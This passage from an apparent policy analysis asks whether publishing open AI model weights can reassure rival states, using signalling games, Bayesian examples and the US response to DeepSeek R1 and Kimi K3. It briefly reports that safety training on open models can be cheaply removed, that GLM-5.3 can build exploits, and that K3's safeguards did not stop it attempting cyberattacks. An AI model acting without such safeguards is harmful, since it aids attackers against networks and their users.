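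| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile states risk the same loss by cooperating, but only a hostile state also gives up a gain. A benign state is therefore always somewhat more willing to take the risk.

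The states play twice, and the first round is for smaller stakes. Suppose each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign, and the first round is worth half as much as the second. If benign states are expected to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones are not, a benign state does better by cooperating:

- cooperate: 0.2 × (1 + 2) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2
- refuse: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

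A hostile state could cooperate first and exploit the other state in the second round, but it does better by exploiting it immediately:

- cooperate: 0.2 × (0.5 + 2) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.1
- refuse: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Cooperation in the first round therefore identifies a benign state. With these payoffs and this level of trust, that result holds only if the first round is worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. If it is worth less, a hostile state will also cooperate to gain more later, and if it is worth more, even a benign state will be too afraid of being exploited to cooperate. At 10 percent trust, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd finds that such a range always exists, so benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

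Yoder and Haynes tested this by having people play the game in a laboratory. Cooperation worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but benign players still cooperated much less often than they should have, and low initial trust did more damage than the theory predicts. Officials in Washington who already distrust China may likewise respond less to a reassuring act than the evidence justifies.

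### The argument that sharing is reassuring

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows. A state with a strong model could use it against a rival. If it publishes the model, or lets a company do so, the rival gets the same model and the sender can never take it back. A state that planned to exploit its advantage would have kept it, so one that shares it is probably not planning to. This depends on four premises, besides the assumption that the government really did choose to allow the release:

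1. The sender cannot undo the release.
2. The sender would have had an advantage over the rival if it had kept the model.
3. A hostile state would lose more by giving up that advantage than a peaceful one.
4. A hostile state would not gain enough in return to make up for the loss.

A release is permanent. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding a model's weights has a capability that no vendor can withdraw. By publishing the weights, the sender gives up the ability to coerce users by threatening to switch the model off. Foreign users of Anthropic's Fable had no such protection in June 2026. The sender still keeps some leverage, because users will eventually want a better model and it can refuse to publish the next one.

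It is harder to show that the sender gave up an advantage over its rival. China's published models have trailed the best American ones, so the United States could gain little capability from them. Countries without strong models of their own gained much more. A Chinese release might therefore reassure a country like Indonesia that China doesn't mean to keep AI to itself, but give the United States little reason to feel safer.

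A hostile state would plausibly lose more than a peaceful one by releasing a model with abilities that one state would use against another. For example, a state planning cyberattacks would lose the benefit of surprise by publishing the model it meant to use. If the model is mainly good at office work, hostile and peaceful states would lose about the same amount in sales.

The premise about gains is the weakest. A state that wants to dominate other countries may value their dependence on its technology more than a peaceful state would, giving it another reason to publish.

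### When the advantage lies in the future

In Kydd's game, a hostile state that cooperates misses an immediate chance to exploit its rival. Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the best chance comes later. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Their proposals include tighter congressional oversight of covert action, AI chips held in a third country, and weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They do not discuss publishing weights, so applying their reasoning to open releases goes beyond what they wrote.

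In one adaptation of Fearon's signaling games, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses how costly a signal to send. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that an aggressive A would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage later, while a restrained A would gain nothing. A restrained A would give up at most 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would give up as much as 60, because peace saves it 10 now and lets it take 50 later. If A gives away a model worth 5, B learns nothing about A's intent, since both types would do so. If B demanded a sacrifice of 20 instead, only the restrained type would refuse. A bigger gift is therefore no more convincing as a sign of restraint in this game,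 as long as A loses the same amount whatever it does later.

Patell and Guest call this mismatch between present losses and future gains the power-shift problem. They add that if AI makes a country much richer, sums that look enormous today may seem trivial to it. By releasing a model openly, a country might give up a few months' lead, and its companies might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. A government that expected to dominate the world would gladly accept those losses to keep its rivals calm.

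A penalty for breaking a promise can work better. In the same example, a penalty of at least 50 for exploiting the advantage would stop even an aggressive A, so B would no longer need to know A's type, which would remain hidden. Publishing weights creates no such penalty, because the sender loses exclusive control of the model regardless of how the sender later behaves.

A release could also help by reducing the 50 itself. If A published every model as soon as it was trained, B would always have models just as good. This would resemble what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an act that makes it impossible to exploit the advantage later. But publishing one model leaves A with its chips, its data and its next model, and so with nearly all of the 50. B would also have to be sure that A had no secret systems, and it could not confirm that from public weights.

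A state also could not reassure its rivals by publishing a model trained to refuse to attack them. Anyone with the weights can easily remove that training, so the state might be running a copy without it on its own servers.

The other difficulty is the type-shift problem: leaders change, and so do their aims. Suppose a release leaves a rival 90 percent confident that a government is restrained, but every year a restrained government has a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive. If aggressive governments never turn back, the rival should be only 53 percent confident after five years:

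0.9 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.53

The permanence of a release makes it slightly better evidence of intent. A future Chinese leader could not take back Kimi K3, but could stop the publication of its successors.

These problems are most serious if B is sure that A will obtain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real rivals would be much less certain, and that weaker measures could then be enough. Suppose B would lose 40 if A exploited its advantage and 10 in a war. B should then attack only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 25 percent. If B thinks AI has only an even chance of producing such an advantage, it should attack only if it thinks A is more than 50 percent likely to be aggressive. A release that lowered B's estimate of that likelihood from 55 to 45 percent could prevent a war, although B would still be far from reassured. But the release has to lower the estimate at least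 a little, and whether it does depends on what the state publishes.

### Three releases that test the argument

If a state publishes last year's model, how much it gives away depends on how far behind its rival is. A rival six months behind already has something better, while one 18 months behind would close a third of the gap. In Kydd's terms, the stakes in the first case are usually too low to show good intent, because a hostile state would make the same gesture. OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 comes close to a release of this kind. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI was not giving away its "crown jewels", and the company released GPT-5 as a closed model the same week.

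A sender that is behind can give up just as little by releasing its latest model, as Helen Toner of CSET suggested in remarks that Gordon quotes in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*. The way Chinese companies behave without a lead is therefore a risky basis for predicting how China would behave with one.

A state might instead publish a model that only countries with large computing resources can run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Stored at half a byte each, the parameters alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten 140-gigabyte chips. A country would need many more chips to serve millions of people.

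Such a release helps the sender's best-equipped rival most. If K3 had been ahead of every American model, publishing it would have been a real sacrifice, because American companies had the chips to use it at once. Open releases offer less to the poor countries that Chinese officials speak of helping. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, points out that publishing weights passes the cost of computing on to the countries that adopt them. If an American company published a model so large that Chinese companies lacked the chips to serve it widely, Beijing would have little reason to find that reassuring. A state that wanted poorer countries to benefit would publish smaller versions too, as DeepSeek did with R1.

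The most troubling example is a model that is strong in cyberattack and would harm other countries' open networks more than the sender's own. Suppose publishing it brings 15 units of prestige and sales but causes 10 units of harm at home and 30 abroad. A peaceful state that gives foreign harm half the weight of its own would withhold the model, since 15 − 10 − 15 = −10. A state indifferent to foreigners would publish it for a gain of 5, and a hostile state that counted half the foreign harm as a benefit would gain 20. Release is therefore evidence against restraint in this case, even though the sender has irreversibly shared a powerful model.

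K3 was well behind the leading American models in hacking, so GLM-5.3 is a better real example. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. These breaches show that open models can help criminals, but they are weak evidence of Beijing's aims because the attacker could have been anyone.

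It is also doubtful that China would suffer less than the United States. Identity checks on the Chinese internet help police trace who posted a message, but they don't fix security flaws in a bank's software. American companies also have stronger closed models for finding and fixing such flaws. Before inferring intent, a rival would have to estimate which country was more exposed and what the sender's officials believed about that.

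The developer's preparations for the release would be better evidence of intent. A developer that wanted to limit the harm could warn foreign software makers and give them time to fix flaws before it published the weights. If Chinese ministries rushed to fix their own systems in the weeks before a release and nobody warned foreigners, that would be a much worse sign than the release alone.

### Xi's speech and China's acts

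Beijing presents open models as generosity. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), delivered at the Shanghai conference, Xi said that China was "committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He mentioned open source in only one line, but said more about keeping AI "controllable" and called for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

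In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment looked for signs of a change in policy and found that the speech's line on open source restated one from China's 2023 initiative on AI governance. He would have expected more or stronger endorsements if Beijing were fully committed to openness, because open models are its best selling point abroad. Xi also introduced his conclusion with an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes. Sheehan took this as a hint that the policy could change with the technology, though he says he may be over-reading it.

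Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, took the speech as a sign that China was not ready to abandon open source, though she too expected stricter rules on what companies may release. She saw the popularity of Chinese models as a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

Xi's call for control is also ambiguous. Sheehan explains that Chinese officials have used "controllable" to mean either the state's control over its technology or human control over machines. A rival that thought Xi was worried about runaway AI might see a chance for joint work on safety. If it thought he meant state control, it would expect tighter export rules.

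Later actions fit both halves of Xi's speech. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after it, and in October the government drafted export controls on advanced models. Because the speech was compatible with both, it could not have helped a rival predict either, so it is poor evidence of intent even if Xi was sincere.

Xi's more specific promises are better evidence because outsiders can check them. He promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. A thousand places a year is modest, and Sheehan suspects that China will follow through less than it did on its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, because government revenue is shrinking. Keeping the promises would show that China is willing to spend money on goodwill in poorer countries, but not how it would treat the United States.

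Washington was probably not the main audience. In the DigiChina collection, Johanna Costigan says she thinks Xi's language on cultural diversity matters more to countries without leading AI laboratories. At the conference, 29 countries also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it would give China a platform to influence global AI rules and standards.

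### gpt-oss and the American action plan

American statements are more direct about influence. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) said the country needed leading open models "founded on American values". It argued that such models could become global standards in business and research, and so had "geostrategic value". But it let developers decide whether to release their models, and mostly recommended giving researchers and start-ups access to computing power.

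Officials did not all agree, and some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). An earlier analysis by the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, had set the risk that rival states could use American weights to improve their armed forces and intelligence services against the possibility that open models could strengthen ties with allies and developing countries.

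OpenAI published gpt-oss 13 days after the plan. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says the company was supporting the spread of AI "on US-led rails" and describes AI models as "a form of soft power". OpenAI hoped that free models would encourage "swing states" to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It also said it had designed the models to align with American policy priorities.

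A Chinese official could hardly find this reassuring, since the company presented the release as a way to win other countries away from systems like China's. OpenAI had reason to use patriotic language whatever its real motive, because it wanted the goodwill of an administration that had just asked for American open models. The statement may therefore not be sincere, even though a sender trying to look harmless would not write this way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded earlier in 2025, after DeepSeek's success, that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness. Commercial competition with Chinese models may explain gpt-oss at least as well as a wish to spread democracy.

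OpenAI published the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets Chinese companies use them as freely as anyone else, and kept GPT-5 closed. A company mainly interested in customers would do this, and so would one trying to spread American influence without giving away its lead.

The House committees nevertheless describe Chinese open-weight distribution as "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These statements are good evidence that some Chinese officials want influence, but weaker evidence that they planned any particular release. A Chinese committee could make a similar case against the United States by quoting the action plan and OpenAI. Daniels and Dohmen (2026),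 in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, note that both governments' plans call for open models, and they treat these models as an important source of soft power for each country.

### Telling the motives apart

Generosity, market capture, influence over third countries and retaliation for chip controls could each explain why a strong Chinese model is free. They can also coexist, for example if a company wants customers and officials want influence. Webster suggests that leaders who wish to hit back at the chip controls may like the way cheap, capable open models threaten the high prices of American companies. To separate the motives, a rival has to look at what happens after the release:

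| Motive | Acts that would support it | Acts that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Small versions for cheap hardware, and free terms that last | Tighter terms once users find it hard to switch |
| Market capture | Fees for large users and paid successors | Free release of models that customers would pay for, with nothing else to sell them |
| Influence over third countries | Better terms for friendly governments, or threats to withhold new models in a dispute | The same terms for governments that defy the sender |
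| Retaliation for chip controls | Official pressure on companies to publish, which eases when the controls do | Well-supplied companies keep their models closed and officials don't object |

The House committees report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Suppose that only one of the four motives was at work and that each was equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that the chance of this change in terms was 5 percent under generosity, 60 percent under market capture, 20 percent under influence and 15 percent under retaliation. Because these figures add up to 100, they are also the probabilities of the four motives after the change. The release alone would hardly have changed the initial estimate, because a release was likely under all four motives.

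The committees instead interpret the new licences as the stage at which China begins to profit from dependence it created on purpose. But a government that wanted dependence would probably keep the models free for longer, until customers found it harder to switch. The committees also say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which would give the companies their own reason to charge. The committees' explanation would be more plausible if several developers changed their terms together soon after a meeting with officials.

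Widespread dependence on Chinese AI models does not prove that Beijing sought it, because the same dependence would appear either way. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that adoption of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", which is a reason for other countries to be careful. Beijing's conduct in a dispute would reveal more about its intent. Malaysia, which has competing claims with China in the South China Sea, announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek. If Beijing threatened to withhold new models during a quarrel over those claims, it would show that it was willing to use AI for coercion.

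It is hard to tell whether Chinese companies release open models to retaliate against US chip controls or because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Either motive could lead them to release fewer models if Washington relaxed the controls. Evidence of official pressure on the companies would therefore be more useful than a count of releases.

Even clear evidence that China was generous to Malaysia would not show that it meant the United States no harm, since a state can treat its customers well and still hope to overpower its main rival. Washington would learn more if a Chinese company published a model clearly ahead of every American one, because China would then be giving up an advantage that a hostile state would want to keep. No Chinese model has had such a lead in the official tests published so far.

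## How a rival government reads a release

A developer cannot control what others conclude from its choice of what to publish and when. American officials and investors judged R1 by what they already believed about China and export controls, and many had money or a favourite policy at stake. Within ten days of the release, some cited it as proof that the controls had failed and others as a reason to tighten them.

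### How beliefs shape the evidence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe, and that ambiguous information is the easiest to fit. He thought this was sometimes rational. Just as a physicist doesn't abandon a well-supported theory because of one odd reading, an official has good reason not to change his view of China with every new model release.

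Officials can hold different prior beliefs without being biased. Suppose two officials put the chance that Beijing wants to dominate AI at 20 and 80 percent, and both think a certain release is twice as likely if it does than if it doesn't. Both should raise their estimates, to 33 and 89 percent, though they will still disagree. They are biased if each interprets the release to suit his existing view. One then sees it as a gift and the other as a trap, so the same evidence moves their estimates in opposite directions.

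Jervis also thought that governments overestimate how centralized their rivals are and too readily assume that a rival's actions are aimed at them. Yasir Atalan may have overestimated China's centralization in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. Three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models at about the same time as R1, and he called the releases "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government". His only evidence is that they coincided, but the approaching Lunar New Year, which he mentions, explains the timing at least as well.

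### Experiments on signals

For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon surveyed 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament about a foreign leader's resolve in a dispute. Public threats and military mobilization both made the leader seem more resolved, as the theory of costly signals predicts. But the politicians varied a good deal in how credible they found the same signal, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

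Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied reassurance in *The Price of Peace* (2020), using two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals of good intentions changed the most minds among people who needed reassurance least, which widened the divide in opinion.

Neither study involved AI, and the second surveyed ordinary citizens, so they are only a rough guide to how a White House official would react to published weights. They do suggest that if Beijing released a model to reassure Washington, the release would mostly reassure people who already worried little about China.

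In her historical research, Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely heavily on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while their intelligence analysts give more weight to military capabilities. Unlike a technical report, a free chatbot that displays its reasoning on a senator's phone makes a vivid impression.

### The Sputnik comparison

The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 proved that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach orbit. Many Americans concluded that it was also far ahead in nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, US intelligence, aided by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.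 The public had treated proof that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket as evidence of a large arsenal, and opposition politicians had an interest in encouraging the mistake.

Analysts who rejected the Sputnik comparison in 2025 gave different reasons. Atalan pointed out that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek depended on American chips, but he warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could become a real Sputnik moment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues that R1 was not very surprising. Better algorithms were already improving AI as much as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months would, and the cost of training a model like GPT-4 had fallen tenfold.

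### Why V3 caused less alarm

Nvidia's shares fell 18 percent on 27 January 2025, which took $589 billion off the company's value, and rose about 9 percent the next day, according to Mok. The rebound recovered about two fifths of the loss. Investors were reacting largely to DeepSeek's low training cost, which suggested that AI companies might need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in its V3 report 32 days before the fall, and Nvidia's shares did not crash then. Specialists noticed the figure immediately, including Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who joked about the size of the budget on the day the report appeared.

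R1 did give investors something new. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, while R1 matched OpenAI's more advanced o1 at a price about 90 percent lower. An investor could reasonably have ignored V3 and worried about R1. But this doesn't explain why the crash came a week after R1's release. American markets were closed for a holiday on 20 January, the day R1 was released, and then traded for four days before Nvidia's shares fell.

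The main change that week was how many people were paying attention. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries. Trump presented the $500 billion Stargate plan, which gave people a reason to ask whether AI needed so much money. Investors also watch one another, so someone who had understood the V3 report in December might have seen no reason to sell until others were likely to.

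The size of a market reaction is therefore a poor measure of how much a release has revealed. A government estimating DeepSeek's capabilities should have revised its estimate when the V3 report came out and again when R1's weights were released, but not when Nvidia's shares fell. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI, a US government body, tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then "languish[ed]" for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do with them. During those months, people outside the department had to rely on the press and the market to judge R1.

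Trump responded more calmly than investors did. He called R1 "a wake-up call" for American industry, but also a positive development, because companies might now get the same result for less money. Other governments worried more about their citizens' data than about chips. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and Italy's privacy regulator opened an investigation. R1's efficiency impressed engineers and frightened investors, while some of the countries that China might have hoped to win over saw the release as a security risk.

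### Opposite lessons for export controls

Atalan concluded from R1 that "export controls cannot kill innovation" and wanted Washington to replace its blanket restrictions with more targeted ones. The Foundation for American Innovation drew the opposite conclusion, mainly because it expected the controls to work slowly. They had taken full effect only in October 2023, and a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver. The foundation also quoted Liang Wenfeng's remark that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek but the ban on advanced chips was.

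The two sides could agree on every fact about R1 and still disagree about the controls. Suppose each begins with even odds that the controls work. Someone who expects quick results might put the chance of a model like R1 at 10 percent if they work and 60 percent if they don't. After R1, that person should think it only 14 percent likely that the controls work:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

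Someone who expects a delay of several years might put the two chances at 50 and 60 percent, and should then move their estimate only to 45 percent. R1 itself does not show who is right about the delay.

They could also disagree about policy for another reason. The foundation argues that if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times farther on the same fuel, oil reserves would have become more valuable. In the same way, if DeepSeek's methods get more out of every chip, China loses more with each chip that Washington withholds. This is a good argument as long as China cannot make enough chips of its own. The delivery company Meituan later provided much better evidence on that point than R1, which DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's chips. Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) quotes Paul Triolo as saying that in October 2022, when the controls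 began, nobody could have imagined a Chinese company training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters this way.

Atalan and the foundation both recommended better enforcement, and both expected greater efficiency to increase demand for chips.

Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). This belief is convenient for anyone with a low opinion of Chinese laboratories, because it lets them accept R1's test scores without raising that opinion. It may still be partly true. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

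### What Washington did about DeepSeek

The first American measures treated DeepSeek as a risk to government data. The House of Representatives told congressional offices they were not authorized to use it for official business. By mid-February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had imposed restrictions, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had proposed banning Chinese models from state devices, as Inside Global Tech (2025) reports. A Senate bill, summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would have required the White House budget office to write rules for removing the app from federal agencies. In December 2025, Congress passed a law aimed at DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

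The broadest measure is an order from the Department of Homeland Security, described in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The department dated the order 24 July 2026 but did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them immediately, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies may ask for an exception within 60 days. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

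Most of the risks in the order come from DeepSeek's own app and servers. The department says the servers are in China, Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access to them, and officials' prompts could reveal sensitive information. These risks disappear when an agency downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. The order also says the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would apply to a downloaded copy too. But the order is a response to the supplier being Chinese, and would make almost as much sense if R1 had been a mediocre but popular model.

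The order's scope is also unclear. Brand and Lambert ask whether it covers Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. If it does, agencies would have to give up an American product because Chinese models were used to train it. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

The order's timing, eight days after Moonshot launched K3, was probably a coincidence, because the order followed a federal council's recommendation that must have taken some time to prepare. K3 was more closely connected to a wider debate about restricting Chinese open models. In late July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, which most of Silicon Valley opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton wrote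 to Lutnick on 29 July about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that people should use excellent open models.

The former State Department official thinks that a rushed ban would fail because it would not reach copies already downloaded, and would begin with public tests and voluntary standards. The Commerce Department could then use its powers over foreign technology to restrict particular developers, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024, or a whole category of products, as it did with Chinese connected cars in January 2025. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* opposes a different proposal, to limit open releases by American companies. It warns that other countries would build on Chinese models, which account for 41 percent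 of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face.

### Whether R1 weakened the export controls

Some analysts thought that R1's release was meant to make American export controls look futile. That aim remains unproven, but it is still worth asking whether R1 had the effect. The main American decisions on chips since then point in both directions:

| Date | Decision | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
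| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration rescinds the AI Diffusion framework | Looser, mainly for other countries |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule on Chinese companies' remote access | Tighter |

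The chip sales to China that US officials approved in the second half of 2025 have explanations other than R1. Nvidia lobbied hard to sell the H20, and Lutnick linked the July decision to trade talks in which Washington wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. R1 may have helped Nvidia argue that export controls only pushed Chinese companies to manage without its chips, but there is no public evidence that officials would have refused the sales if DeepSeek had never published the model.

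R1's first effect, if it had one, was the opposite of its supposed aim. Mok reports that within days of the crash the administration was considering new curbs on the H20. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommended these curbs, and the administration imposed them in April. The foundation had also asked for limits on remote access to chips through cloud services, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on this on 16 November, according to CNAS (2026). But officials had been trying to close gaps in the controls since 2023, so it would be just as careless to credit R1 with the tighter rules.

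Even the looser rules had less effect than they seemed to. The Washington Post reports that in July 2026 an official told Congress very few of the newly permitted chips had gone to China. R1 probably did not persuade Washington to give up the controls, though it clearly made them more controversial and briefly cost Nvidia's shareholders a great deal of money.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

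Before K3, many people in Washington believed that China was well behind. In April 2026, CAISI had estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at about eight months. A week before K3's launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

The day after Kimi K3's launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Chan's *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) was more restrained, saying that the gap was much smaller than people had thought and that distillation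 alone could hardly explain K3. But when the British and American institutes published their joint test on 23 July, Lutnick cited it as proof that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States still led.

These statements are compatible, because a two-month lag would mean that K3 was still behind but that the gap had narrowed from eight months. The joint test supports both sides, since K3 was better at hacking than the previous best open model but far worse than the leading American models.

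The two sides also relied on evidence about different abilities. The optimists about China pointed to Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. K3 ranked first there for building the visible part of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lutnick relied on a preliminary official test that covered only hacking. Neither was a sound basis for judging the whole race, because Arena's rankings are better evidence of what customers will like and the official test of what an attacker could do.

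The figure of "weeks" is also easy to misread. On Arena's general text ranking, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship only weeks earlier, until Fable 5 appeared in June. Moonshot could still need longer than that to match Fable 5. In an invented example, the best American model scores 100 in May and 130 in June, while Chinese models gain five points a month and reach 100 in July. China is then about two months behind, measured from when the American model scored 100, but it will need six more months to reach 130.

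Many Americans used K3 to argue for something they already wanted. TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* collects several reactions:

| Who | Lesson drawn from K3 |
|---|---|
| David Sacks, adviser to Trump | The United States should regulate AI and data centres less |
| Vinod Khosla, technology investor | Immigration policy is scaring away talent |
| Gary Marcus, critic of the AI industry | Congress should investigate, given the sums American companies plan to spend |
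| Gavin Baker, investment manager | Cheaper models are bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for chipmakers and cloud companies |

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that Sacks had argued for the same policy for years. He may be right about the policy, but he would probably have made the same argument after any strong Chinese release, so his alarm is weak evidence of how good K3 is. An official in Beijing who took that alarm as Washington's considered estimate would have been misled, because Lutnick was publicly saying almost the opposite in the same month.

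Investors reacted less sharply to K3 than they had to R1. The Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent the day after K3's launch, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, compared with about 3 percent on the day of Nvidia's record loss after R1. Technology shares were already falling, so K3 caused only part of the 1.4 percent drop. Investors also had less to learn from K3, because they already knew from R1 that a Chinese start-up could come close to the American frontier. The smaller drop therefore does not mean that K3 was the weaker release.

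Representative Ro Khanna drew a third lesson from the official test, that China's progress is a danger the government was badly prepared for. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) quoted the test's finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. He also asked about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments. If those reports are true, foreign and American readers should give less weight to the results the department publishes, because it may be choosing the ones that suit it.
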